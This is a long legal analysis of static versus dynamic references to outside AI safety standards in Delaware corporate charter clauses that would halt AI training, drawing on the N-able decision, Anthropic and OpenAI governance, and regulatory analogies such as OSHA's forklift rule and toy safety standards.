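# Static and Dynamic References to Outside AI Standards in Corporate Charter Halt Triggers

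## Charter halt triggers and the two ways to refer to an outside standard

A halt trigger is a condition in a company's charter that, once met, requires the company to stop specified AI training or not to begin it. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document filed with the state to create a corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their charters may contain and how the companies can change them.

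The drafter of a halt trigger has to specify what would set it off. The simplest way is to write a figure into the charter. Delaware law also allows the drafter, within limits, to refer to a standard that someone else maintains, such as a statute's definition or an outside organisation's test result. A static reference means the standard as it stood on a stated date, whatever happens to it later, while a dynamic reference means the standard as others amend it from time to time. A figure in the charter works like a static reference, since it stays the same until the corporation amends the charter.

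### Who can change a charter

Section 242 of the Delaware General Corporation Law sets the procedure for amending a charter. The board of directors adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote. The amendment needs a majority of all outstanding stock entitled to vote, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If the amendment would harm the particular rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. The corporation then files a certificate of amendment with the state. A few minor changes, such as a new corporate name, normally need no stockholder vote.

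A charter can also require more than a majority vote. Under section 242, the corporation can remove such a requirement only by the same higher vote. A drafter could therefore require, say, two-thirds of the votes for any change to the halt trigger.

How much protection this adds depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of its initial public offering on 20 November 2026, so it now has public stockholders. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the offering, a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally. A company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders holds that share. If the board adopted a resolution for an ordinary charter amendment, the founders could pass it alone, unless a class vote applied or the charter required a larger majority. Under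 a two-thirds rule, they would also need about a third of the remaining votes.

A company policy is much easier to change than a charter, as Anthropic's history shows. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier commitment was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. Many people had read it as binding, though. Section 242 did not apply to the change because the commitment was in a policy, not in the certificate of incorporation.

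### What a halt trigger can refer to

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) as a provisional threshold for deciding which developers had to report to the government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that such a threshold is attractive because developers can measure training compute and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. A halt trigger based on compute could therefore prevent a training run from beginning. Capabilities are harder to predict, and some come to light only well after a developer has finished the model.

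A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a law or a company's policy, at which further duties apply. Executive Order 14110 listed several such abilities, including substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first. By early 2026, Williams and Freund had counted 11 other companies with similar documents. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

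An *evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer, such as the nonprofit METR, that tests models and reports what they can do. An evaluator's finding can be a score on a scale or a judgement that a model has or lacks a particular ability.

### Four sample clauses

Each clause below begins with the words "The Corporation shall not begin or continue to train any AI model that …". A real charter would define the capitalised terms, naming the regulator, the statute and so on. The Adoption Date is the day the clause enters the charter.

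| | Static version | Dynamic version |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute clause** | "… uses more than 10^26 operations in training." | "… uses more operations in training than the figure that the Regulator sets from time to time." |
| **Statute clause** | "… meets the Act's definition of a frontier model, as the Act stood on the Adoption Date." | "… meets the Act's definition of a frontier model, as the legislature amends the Act from time to time." |
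| **Framework clause** | "… reaches the Threshold in the Framework, as the Framework stood on the Adoption Date." | "… reaches the Threshold in the Framework, as its publisher amends the Framework from time to time." |
| **Evaluator clause** | "… the Evaluator finds to have the Capability, under the tests and scale that the Evaluator used on the Adoption Date." | "… the Evaluator finds to have the Capability, under the tests and scale that the Evaluator uses when it makes the finding." |

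Lawmakers have already written provisions close to both versions of the compute clause. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations until 1 January 2027, after which a state agency would have set it. If the agency had adopted no regulation by then, the original figure would have stayed in force until it did. The bill also included a cost condition of $100 million, which the agency could not have changed.

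The European Union's AI Act illustrates the difference between the static and dynamic versions of the statute clause. The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can amend that figure as technology develops. Suppose a corporation adopted the statute clause today with this definition, and the Commission later raised the figure to 10^26. The static version would still use 10^25, while the dynamic version would use 10^26 without any amendment to the charter.

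Definitions like this also carry lighter consequences than a halt trigger. Executive Order 14110 used its figure to determine who had to file reports, and a government may reasonably want reports from developers whose training it does not want to stop. A drafter who borrows the definition therefore needs a separate reason to think it marks the right point to halt.

Even with a static reference, somebody still has to decide whether a given model meets the standard. For the compute clause, this mostly means counting. For the evaluator clause, the evaluator has to run its tests and publish a result, but it may decline to do so or lack access to the model. The framework clause is more awkward because developers generally judge for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that its old policy created a perverse incentive not to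 declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could bring costly safeguards or even a pause. A charter clause that relied on the same declaration would create the same incentive, whether its reference was static or dynamic.

### The two risks

A fixed condition may stop matching the danger its drafters wanted to catch. This problem is clearest for training compute, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. If developers find more efficient training methods, a highly capable model that would have needed more than 10^26 operations in the year of adoption may later need fewer, and the static compute clause would then not cover it.

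A fixed computing threshold can also become too broad. Computing power tends to get cheaper, so a threshold that only the richest developers could once reach may come to cover models that are cheap to train and unremarkable for their time. SB 1047 guarded against this by excluding models that cost less than $100 million to train. A charter with a fixed threshold could require a corporation to stop training a model that no longer worries anybody, and the corporation could resume only after amending its charter.

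A dynamic reference carries the risk that people the stockholders did not choose will change the condition. Agency officials could change it under the compute clause, legislators under the statute clause, and the evaluator's staff under the evaluator clause. Their reasons may be good but unrelated to when a particular company should stop training. They could loosen the condition until it never triggers a halt, or tighten it until it halts work the stockholders meant to allow. A two-thirds voting requirement prevents neither, because it protects only the charter's words, and the words "from time to time" stay the same when the outside standard changes.

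When the framework clause refers to the corporation's own framework, the directors and executives whose freedom of action the clause exists to limit can change the condition. If Anthropic's charter had contained a dynamic reference to the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 of the policy would have ended the commitment's effect under the charter too, without a stockholder vote or a filing in Delaware. A static reference to the earlier version would have survived, but it would have bound Anthropic to a set of safeguards that the company had come to regard as partly unworkable for one developer acting alone.

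### Whether any developer's charter has a halt trigger

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The wording has changed since the 2021 certificate, which referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

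A purpose of this kind allows a board to stop training but does not say when it must. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the effect as giving the board "legal latitude", and experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought the company would have wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement summarises the charter's purpose, its share classes and their votes, but mentions no condition that would oblige the company to stop training. The company does not appear to be seeking one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants most such measures to apply across the industry.

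OpenAI has long published a statement of principles called the "OpenAI Charter", which is separate from its certificate of incorporation. The statement contains something like a halt trigger, a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's Attorney General required the new corporation to use these principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group of advocates who had opposed the original plan, notes that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the corporation legally.

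According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the certificate requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must approve any change to the article that states the mission, as long as it holds a special class of shares. An article with this protection would be a suitable place for a halt trigger. The existing safety rule, however, only limits what directors may consider and leaves the decision to them.

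The parent's Safety and Security Committee has a power that comes closer, since it can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power is discretionary and covers release, not training. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

OpenAI's closest thing to a training trigger is in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which the company is to stop further development once it assesses a model as having "critical" capabilities in certain fields. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work as a model called Astra approached that level in cyber operations, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Because the framework is a company policy, OpenAI can amend it without a charter vote.

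None of these accounts describes a halt trigger in either company's charter. The four sample clauses are therefore proposals, with no record of boards applying them or courts interpreting them. Evidence about how they would work has to come partly from comparable texts, mainly statutes and financial contracts that use outside standards. The rest has to come from how quickly a compute figure becomes outdated and how often governments, developers and evaluators revise the standards they publish.

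## What Delaware's statute and court decisions allow a charter to borrow

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board manages the business unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter limit the powers of the corporation and its directors in any way that does not conflict with state law. A clause forbidding certain training runs is such a limit. It is less clear whether the clause can take its condition from an outside source, as every sample clause except the static compute clause does.

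### Section 102(d)

The main rule on outside sources, section 102(d) of the Delaware Code, lets a charter provision depend on facts "ascertainable" outside the charter, as long as the charter "clearly and explicitly" sets out how those facts operate on the provision. The term "facts" includes any event, such as "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation". The definition is open-ended, so other things may also count.

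Under Section 102(d), an outside fact cannot determine the corporation's name, its registered office, the number of shares it may issue, how long it exists, or its directors' protection from personal liability for damages. None of these exclusions covers a ban on training, but they limit what a drafter can attach to one. For example, the charter could not end the corporation's existence when an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, or remove directors' liability protection if they ignore the finding.

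The legislature added section 102(d) in 2004. According to Cooley's *2004 Delaware Code Amendments* (2004), a law firm's summary, the statute already allowed the terms of stock and of merger agreements to depend on outside facts, and the amendment extended this to the rest of the charter.

### The N-able decision

In July 2024, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, issued the most detailed ruling on what counts as a fact. The case concerned N-able, a company that SolarWinds had spun off in 2021. Before the spin-off, the two private equity firms that controlled SolarWinds, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, had N-able sign an agreement giving them a say over many of its decisions. For instance, N-able needed their written consent to hire or dismiss its chief executive or to borrow more than $300 million.

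The law at the time required restrictions of this kind on a board to be in the charter. N-able's charter did not contain them, but it made three of its provisions "subject to" the agreement. When a stockholder sued, the company argued that those words made the agreement part of the charter.

In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) began with the wording of the statute and rejected the argument. The General Corporation Law has only one recurring phrase that lets a document rely on outside sources, and it refers to facts. Laster used dictionary definitions to describe a fact as an event or something that actually exists, as distinct from its legal effect. A provision is a clause in a statute, contract or other legal instrument.

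On this reading, the charter must contain the rule itself, and an outside fact is a specific input to that rule. For example, a charter can state that the company must stop training if an event occurs, and leave readers to look elsewhere to learn whether it has occurred. Laster found support in the treatment of preferred stock. When a board uses its authority under the charter to create a new series of shares, it must file a document setting out their rights, and that document becomes part of the charter. The board cannot instead refer to a list of rights kept elsewhere.

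Laster then gave policy reasons for the same conclusion, beginning with public filing. Every corporation files its charter with Delaware's Secretary of State, so that anyone can find out what the corporation may do and who controls it. If the charter borrows terms from a private contract, the public copy is incomplete. N-able argued that public companies disclose such contracts and that stockholders can ask to inspect them. Laster answered that private companies need not disclose them, and that a stockholder would first have to suspect that a contract existed and then keep asking in case it had changed. He added that disclosing a statutory violation does not cure it.

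Another reason was the stockholder vote. If a charter incorporates a contract, the parties can change the charter by changing the contract, without following section 242. This was a real possibility at N-able, where the parties had already amended the agreement in December 2021 to change the investors' consent and nomination rights. Laster added that a charter cannot create its own amendment procedure, such as one that requires only the board's approval.

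Laster also compared charters with legislation. Forming a corporation in Delaware once required a special act of the legislature, and he regarded issuing a charter as an exercise of state power even now. The legislature cannot delegate its lawmaking, so it could not pass a statute whose terms private parties were free to rewrite. Laster concluded that a charter cannot work that way either. But the Delaware authority he quoted allows the legislature to delegate some tasks. It must set the policy and the legal principles itself, but it may let an official "ascertain the facts and conditions" to which they apply. This division of tasks resembles his distinction between provisions and facts.

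He therefore held that the three references to the agreement had no effect.

### The AIM, Bumble and Bicoastal cases

Laster accepted that the line between facts and provisions can be hard to draw, and discussed several earlier cases close to that line. In *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* (2023), a company's bylaws used definitions of "affiliate" and "associate" from federal securities law. The reference was dynamic because regulators can change those definitions. Laster acknowledged that the bylaws had technically incorporated an external standard that could change, but he saw no problem with this because the parties to a private contract cannot revise a government regulation whenever they like.

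A clause in a statute is a provision under Laster's dictionary definition, so the distinction between facts and provisions cannot explain why he accepted the AIM bylaws. His explanation depended on who controls the borrowed text. For a halt trigger, who can amend the standard may therefore matter as much as whether the reference is static or dynamic. But the remark has limited weight because it concerned bylaws, nobody in the AIM case had challenged the definitions, and Laster did not need to approve them to decide against N-able.

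He also compared the AIM bylaws with section 394 of the General Corporation Law, which makes the corporate statute "and all amendments thereof" part of every Delaware charter (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 394*). Every charter therefore already contains a dynamic reference, and stockholders get no vote when the legislature changes the statute.

The comparison with section 394 supports the dynamic statute clause, but it is not exact. The legislature imposes section 394's reference to the law that creates corporations, whereas a drafter would choose the statute clause and might refer to an act of Congress, another state's law or the European Union's AI Act. Laster wrote of "an external statute or regulation" without limiting the phrase to American law. His reason also applies to European legislation, which a Delaware corporation cannot amend at will either, but the AIM definitions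 came from federal law, so he had no need to consider foreign law.

N-able relied on two other cases. In *Colon v. Bumble* (2023), the charter gave a share ten votes if a "Principal Stockholder" held it, and the principal stockholders were the parties to an outside contract. Laster considered this acceptable because the charter contained the voting formula and the contract supplied only a fact, the identity of the parties.

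The other case, the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Bicoastal Corp.* (1991), was more helpful to N-able. The terms of Bicoastal's preferred stock barred the company from redeeming shares if doing so would violate a covenant in any of its contracts. Laster read this restriction as depending on a yes-or-no fact, whether the redemption would cause a breach, although it seems at first to borrow the terms of every contract the company has.

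*Bicoastal* may be the best precedent for a dynamic clause that refers to a private document. The Supreme Court upheld the restriction on redemptions even though the set of forbidden redemptions could change without a charter amendment as the company signed new contracts and renegotiated old ones. A drafter could use the same form to prohibit any training that "would violate the Framework".

That wording might not be enough, because almost any borrowed rule can be restated as a yes-or-no question about compliance. N-able's charter could have prohibited any act that "would violate the Stockholders Agreement", which would have had much the same effect as the incorporation that Laster refused to allow. A company can also change its own safety framework alone, whereas it normally needs the other party's agreement to change a covenant.

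### The sample clauses under Laster's reasons

The table below applies Laster's three policy reasons to each sample clause. The last column is a prediction, since no court is known to have ruled on a halt trigger.

| Clause | Public filing: where is the standard? | Stockholder vote: who can change the standard without one? | Delegation: what does the outsider decide? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
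| **Compute, static** | In the charter | Nobody | Nothing | Valid |
| **Compute, dynamic** | In the Regulator's published rules | The Regulator | The figure | Probably valid |
| **Statute, static** | In an earlier version of a public law | Nobody | Nothing after adoption | Probably valid |
| **Statute, dynamic** | In a public law | The legislature | The definition | Probably valid |
| **Framework, static** | In a dated private document | Nobody | Nothing after adoption | Doubtful |
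| **Framework, dynamic** | In a private document that can change | The publisher, which may be the corporation | The meaning of the Threshold | Probably invalid |
| **Evaluator, static** | Partly in the Evaluator's dated tests | Nobody | Whether a model has the Capability | Probably valid if the charter describes the Capability |
| **Evaluator, dynamic** | Partly in the Evaluator's current tests | The Evaluator | Whether a model has the Capability, and how to test for it | Probably valid if the charter describes the Capability, but easier to challenge |

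Section 102(d) and the AIM case both support the dynamic compute clause. Section 102(d) lists a determination by a body as a fact, and a regulator's figure is such a determination. The figure is also a public rule like the one in the AIM case. This clause is probably a little safer than the dynamic statute clause, because a single figure looks more like an input than a definition does.

Copying the standard into the charter is the safest course. The text is then in the public filing, nobody can change it without following section 242, and no outsider has power over it. This is easy for a short standard such as Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is met when a model compresses two years of progress into one and takes a sentence or two to state. A long framework with detailed test procedures would be harder to copy, and anything confidential in it would become public. The law firm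 Paul, Weiss (2024) drew a similar lesson from the decision, advising drafters to put substantive terms in the charter where feasible and to consider minimising references to private agreements.

A dated reference to a private document, as in the static framework clause, prevents the corporation from avoiding a stockholder vote by editing the document. But a person who obtains the charter from the Secretary of State still cannot tell from it when training must stop. They would need a copy of the dated version, which the publisher might have taken down. Laster concluded that a charter's operative provisions must appear in the charter, and adding a date to a reference to a private document does not meet that requirement. The corporation could attach the document to the charter and file both, but that amounts to copying the document into the charter.

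The evaluator clause is different because it depends on somebody making a finding. Section 102(d) itself lists "a determination … by any person or body" as an example of a fact. The history of the phrase also suggests that the determination can involve a good deal of judgement. In *Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994), the Court of Chancery held that directors who had set a minimum price for a merger could not delegate the decision on any higher price to a third party. As Laster recounts, the legislature responded by allowing a board to set the merger price by reference to outside facts, including a person's determination. Valuing a company takes judgement, as does deciding whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

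An evaluator's rulebook is harder to describe as a fact because it sets out which abilities count, how the evaluator tests for them and what score is high enough. If the charter refers to "the Capability" as the evaluator's rulebook defines it, the evaluator can change the condition by changing the definition. If the charter describes the ability in its own words, the evaluator only decides whether a particular model has it. The legislature may give an official a similar role, in which the official finds the facts to which a policy applies but does not set the policy.

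A better version of the evaluator clause might therefore cover any model that "the Evaluator determines, in a published written report, to have an ability listed in Schedule A", where Schedule A is part of the charter. Changes in testing methods would still affect the outcome, but only a charter amendment could change the list of abilities.

A charter must state "clearly and explicitly" how a fact operates, which requires more detail than the sample clauses contain. The charter should specify when a finding takes effect, whether a later retraction lifts the halt, and who takes over if the evaluator closes or stops testing the company's models. Bumble's charter set out exactly how a stockholder's identity affected the votes attached to a share, while N-able's used the phrase "subject to" without explaining how the fact would operate.

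### Arguments for allowing more

A company defending a dynamic framework clause could first distinguish the N-able case on the ground that it concerned a private agreement, whereas developers publish their safety frameworks. A framework also may not be a legal instrument, and if it isn't, its contents would fall outside the definition of "provision" that Laster used.

Publishing the framework is of limited help, because a page on a company's website is not a filing with the state, and Laster did not accept the availability of N-able's agreement as a cure. On the stockholder vote, the framework is in a weaker position than the agreement, because Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy by itself, while N-able needed the investors to change its agreement. A dynamic reference to that policy would come very close to allowing charter amendments by board approval alone, which Laster said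 Delaware does not permit. A framework maintained by an outside body would be easier to defend, because the corporation could not revise it at will, but that body would still be private, so the comparison with the AIM regulation would be incomplete.

The company could make a stronger argument from the text of section 102(d), which includes determinations and actions by "the corporation" among the facts on which a provision can depend. Adopting a new version of a framework is an action by the corporation, so on a literal reading the charter may depend on it.

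This reading has no obvious limit. A charter could require the company to follow whatever rules its board adopts over time, and the stockholder vote in section 242 would then protect very little. Laster's reading gives the words "including the corporation" a smaller but still useful role. A board's decision that a certain model has reached a threshold described in the charter would be a specific input, and a compute figure that the charter required the board to set each year probably would be too. A new framework that redefined the threshold would look much more like a provision.

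The distinction can still produce odd results. A board with the power to set the figure could raise it from 10^26 to 10^30 operations, which would disable the compute clause as effectively as rewriting a framework would. A court might find that the statute permits the clause and still examine how the directors had used their power. *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), which Laster quotes, describes corporate acts as "twice-tested", first under the law and then in equity for breach of duty. But stockholders would have to sue to get that second test, and they might do so after the training run had finished, so a valid clause could still fail to restrain the board.

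Another argument comes from section 220, which gives stockholders a right to inspect corporate records. The legislature rewrote the section in 2025, and in the current text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, those records include the charter and "any agreement or other instrument incorporated by reference" in it. This wording, adopted less than a year after the N-able decision, seems to imply that a charter can incorporate an agreement.

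This is rather weak support, because Section 220 deals with which documents a company must hand over and does not authorise a company to put anything in its charter. The words may be there only to let stockholders see any document a charter mentions, whether or not the reference is valid. They do reduce the filing problem slightly, since stockholders now have an express right to a copy. But a stockholder still has to make a written demand under oath and show a proper purpose, and members of the public have no right under the section.

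Other jurisdictions address the matter more directly. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Filing requirements*, a filed document may depend on facts that include the terms of "any other agreement or document". If such a fact is not publicly available, the corporation must notify the affected shareholders or file an amendment whenever the fact changes. The D.C. Code and an act of the South Dakota Legislature use the same "agreement or document" wording.

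California also lets certain charter provisions depend on outside agreements. According to the text published by Public.Law, the corporation must keep a copy of the agreement and all its amendments, and give them to any shareholder who asks in writing. If the corporation is a party to the agreement, some changes require a shareholder vote, including those that materially alter the rights of a class of shares.

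Delaware's statute contains no comparable wording or safeguards. This contrast supports Laster's reading, because it shows how a legislature can allow borrowing from private documents while also dealing with the problems of notice and voting. The opposing argument is that Delaware's definition of "facts" is expressly open-ended, so it does not exclude documents just because it doesn't mention them.

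### What later decisions and amendments have changed

Laster wrote that, surprisingly, no earlier case had addressed whether a charter can incorporate a private contract. His decision remains the main authority, but it is a trial-court ruling that no higher court has reviewed. *N-able, Inc*, a case summary by the stockholder's law firm, Saxena White, reports that the court entered final judgment and N-able chose not to appeal. No later Delaware decision appears to have addressed the section 102(d) point.

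In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's earlier decision in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis*, which much of the N-able ruling had followed. Laster had invalidated parts of another stockholder agreement in that case for taking too much power from the board. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the court reversed because the stockholder sued too late, nine years after the company disclosed the agreement and six years after the comparable limitation period ran out. The court did not decide whether the agreement had taken too much power from the board. The Moelis case also did not depend on a charter that incorporated an agreement, so the reversal leaves Laster's reading of section 102(d) unchanged.

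The reversal could still affect how long a doubtful halt trigger remains open to challenge. Delay can be a defence when a corporate act is voidable, but not when it is void, meaning that it never had legal effect. The Supreme Court held that the Moelis provisions were voidable because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. A corporation could also have copied a dated framework into its charter, so a court might treat a static framework clause as voidable and refuse to hear a challenge brought many years later.

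A dynamic framework clause is less likely to benefit. Its defect would be that it allows amendments without the vote that section 242 requires, a power the company could not lawfully have given itself even by writing it out in full. A court could therefore treat the clause as void. The Moelis ruling does not settle whether it would be, and the question would not arise if a stockholder sued promptly, as the N-able stockholder did less than two years after the spin-off.

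In 2024 the legislature added section 122(18), which allows a corporation to accept in a governance agreement many of the restrictions that previously had to be in the charter. N-able would no longer need to incorporate its agreement into its charter for such restrictions to take effect. Paul, Weiss concluded that the amendment did not affect the ruling on incorporation by reference. An AI developer might now promise in a governance agreement to halt training, but the parties could then change or end that promise among themselves, without the general stockholder vote needed to amend a charter.

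Morris Nichols' *2025 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law in a Nutshell* (2025), another law firm's summary, lists no change to section 102(d), though it lists one to section 102(f), which covers who pays legal fees in stockholder lawsuits. The 2026 legislation amended only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The change to section 242 concerns votes on the number of shares a company may issue, so it would not make a halt trigger easier or harder to amend.

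A drafter also has to consider what would happen if a court found a reference invalid. When Laster disregarded the references to the agreement in N-able's charter, the provisions on board size and filling vacancies could still operate. The framework clause could not operate without its reference, because it would prohibit training a model that reaches a threshold but leave the threshold undefined. The corporation could probably continue training, which might give management a reason to argue that its own company's clause was invalid. A drafter who wants to use a doubtful reference can guard against this by adding a fixed condition to the charter, such as a compute figure, that applies if the reference fails.

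## How statutes and financial contracts have fared with borrowed standards

Agencies, companies and lenders have used both static and dynamic references to outside standards for decades. Their experience shows how each kind tends to go wrong, but it applies only partly to halt triggers. Most people involved in these cases wanted the borrowed standard to keep working, whereas a developer that reaches its own halt trigger may want it to fail.

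### What a dynamic reference gives away

*Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Dorf, 2008) examines laws that adopt another jurisdiction's law and change automatically when it changes. For example, a state tax code may use the current federal definition of income. This saves the state legislature the work of maintaining its own definition and may give it a better one.

In return, the state gives up some of its lawmaking power, and Dorf argues that the loss grows as the reference becomes harder to revoke. A legislature that can drop the federal definition by an ordinary vote has lost little, while a country that cannot easily leave a supranational body has come closer to giving up sovereignty. A seat in that body reduces the loss but, in Dorf's view, cannot fully make up for it.

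This argument complicates the two-thirds voting requirement that a drafter might add to protect a halt trigger. If the trigger is dynamic, the requirement makes it harder for management to remove the clause, but also harder for stockholders to take back the power they gave an outsider. Representation on the evaluator's standards committee is also awkward, because it would let the developer regain some influence over a condition meant to restrain it.

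References to foreign law are less common, though American law has some. Under the Lacey Act, importing wildlife can be a federal offence because another country's law prohibited taking it. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (Larkin, 2015) discusses the constitutional question this raises about who may make federal law. A charter clause that followed the European Union's AI Act would have a similar structure, although the constitutional limits on Congress do not bind a corporation.

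### Why federal regulations cite dated editions

Federal agencies often require businesses to follow technical standards written by private bodies. Bremer, in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, counted more than 9,500 references to such standards in the Code of Federal Regulations. These references must all be static. The rule in the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) limits each one to the approved edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included."

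Bremer defends this rule because a dated reference lets everyone know what the law requires on a given day. It also makes the agency judge each new edition, since a good edition may be followed by a bad one. Automatic updating would deprive the public of its chance to comment and give the agency's authority to a private organisation, which is close to the delegation concern in the N-able decision. Like Vice Chancellor Laster in that case, Bremer sees less risk in following a statute than in following a private document.

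The Office also presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation. According to Bremer, this keeps agencies from avoiding the publication requirements by moving rules into separate documents. A framework clause that refers to the corporation's own safety framework raises the same problem. The Office must have a copy of each qualifying standard on file, so a static reference does not depend on the publisher keeping an old edition available.

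A dated reference can still bring in undated ones. Bremer describes a fire-safety standard on combustible dust that required compliance with 36 other standards, which in turn referred to more. If those inner references have no dates, it is unclear which editions apply. Similarly, a safety framework frozen on the Adoption Date could require the company to use "current" evaluations, which would make the static framework clause partly dynamic without its drafter intending it.

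Bremer also warns agencies against incorporating advisory language. If a regulation requires compliance with a document that only says what people "should" do, the agency may be unable to enforce that requirement. A charter could have the same problem if it borrows from a safety framework that states what a developer intends or expects to do. The drafter would have to rewrite those passages as obligations first.

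### What happened to the forklift rule

The federal rule on forklifts and similar vehicles shows the drawback of tying a law to one edition of a standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted the rule in 1971, using a private standard from 1969 for design and construction. OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks Design Standard Update* (2022) lists twelve later revisions of that standard. Manufacturers generally followed the newer editions, so a truck built in 1990 would typically have met the 1988 edition rather than the 1969 edition cited in the rule.

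In 2022 OSHA proposed to cite current editions for new trucks. The proposal would also let employers use a truck that met none of the cited editions if they could show that its design was at least as protective. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reports that OSHA has moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions, and J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* explains that the agency does not expect to act on such items within 12 months. The 1969 reference therefore remains in force 55 years after OSHA adopted it.

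A dynamic reference would have caused a different problem. The 1969 standard, known as B56.1, covered powered industrial trucks generally. From 1978 its publisher moved some types into new volumes, and B56.1 now covers only low-lift and high-lift trucks. A rule that followed "B56.1 as amended" would have stopped covering driverless vehicles and rough-terrain forklifts, even though nobody had decided that they no longer needed regulation. The publisher discontinued the separate volume for crane trucks in 1992. An evaluator that reorganises its tests could similarly narrow, by accident, a charter clause that refers to them dynamically.

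The static reference did limited damage because manufacturers had their own reasons to build to newer standards, and so exceeded the unchanged legal minimum. A developer has no comparable reason to halt training when a fixed trigger no longer covers its models, and competition may push it to continue.

### How agencies work around old editions

Updating a reference normally requires a full rulemaking with public comment, so agencies have found several ways to work around outdated ones. Bremer's main example is the Coast Guard, which approves marine equipment before manufacturers sell it. A manufacturer whose design follows a newer edition of a standard can still get approval by showing that it is at least as effective as one that meets the cited edition.

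OSHA inspects workplaces but does not approve equipment in advance. When an employer follows a newer edition of a standard than the one OSHA's rules cite, the agency can treat this as a "de minimis" violation, meaning one with no direct or immediate bearing on safety. The employer still receives a notice of violation, even if nobody sells equipment built to the old edition.

Other methods change the text of the regulation. An agency can make a technical amendment without public comment, but only for matters such as the address where readers can obtain the standard. Some agencies adopt uncontroversial new editions quickly by issuing a direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone files an adverse comment.

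The Coast Guard's method is the most useful one to copy for a halt trigger. A drafter could write an equivalence test, which describes a dangerous model as of a past date and also covers any later model that matches it by other means, such as more efficient training. But a developer would want its new model found different, whereas a manufacturer wants the Coast Guard to find its product equivalent and so has every reason to supply the evidence. The charter should therefore require the developer to show that a model is not equivalent before training continues, or give the decision to somebody else.

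### Toy safety and the right to refuse an update

Congress chose a middle course for toys. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act made a private toy standard, published by ASTM International, mandatory from 2009. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), unless the CPSC tells ASTM within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) reports five revisions since the original edition.

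The Commission's right to refuse changes mattered in 2017, when ASTM's revision included a clause, added without a ballot, that in effect exempted push and pull toys from a noise limit of 85 decibels. The Commission refused that clause because it made the toys less safe, but accepted the rest of the revision. A fully dynamic reference would have adopted the exemption automatically, and a fully static one would have kept out the whole revision, including its improvements.

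In the 2023 edition ASTM set a new limit of 94 decibels for these toys when a child is moving them. The new limit is higher than the old one, but it assumes that the child's ear is 63.5 centimetres from the toy instead of 25, which is a better estimate for a standing toddler. The Commission concluded that the new limit gave the same level of safety as the one that applied before 2017. A charter clause that automatically kept the lower of two thresholds could therefore keep the wrong one if an evaluator changed its method of measurement.

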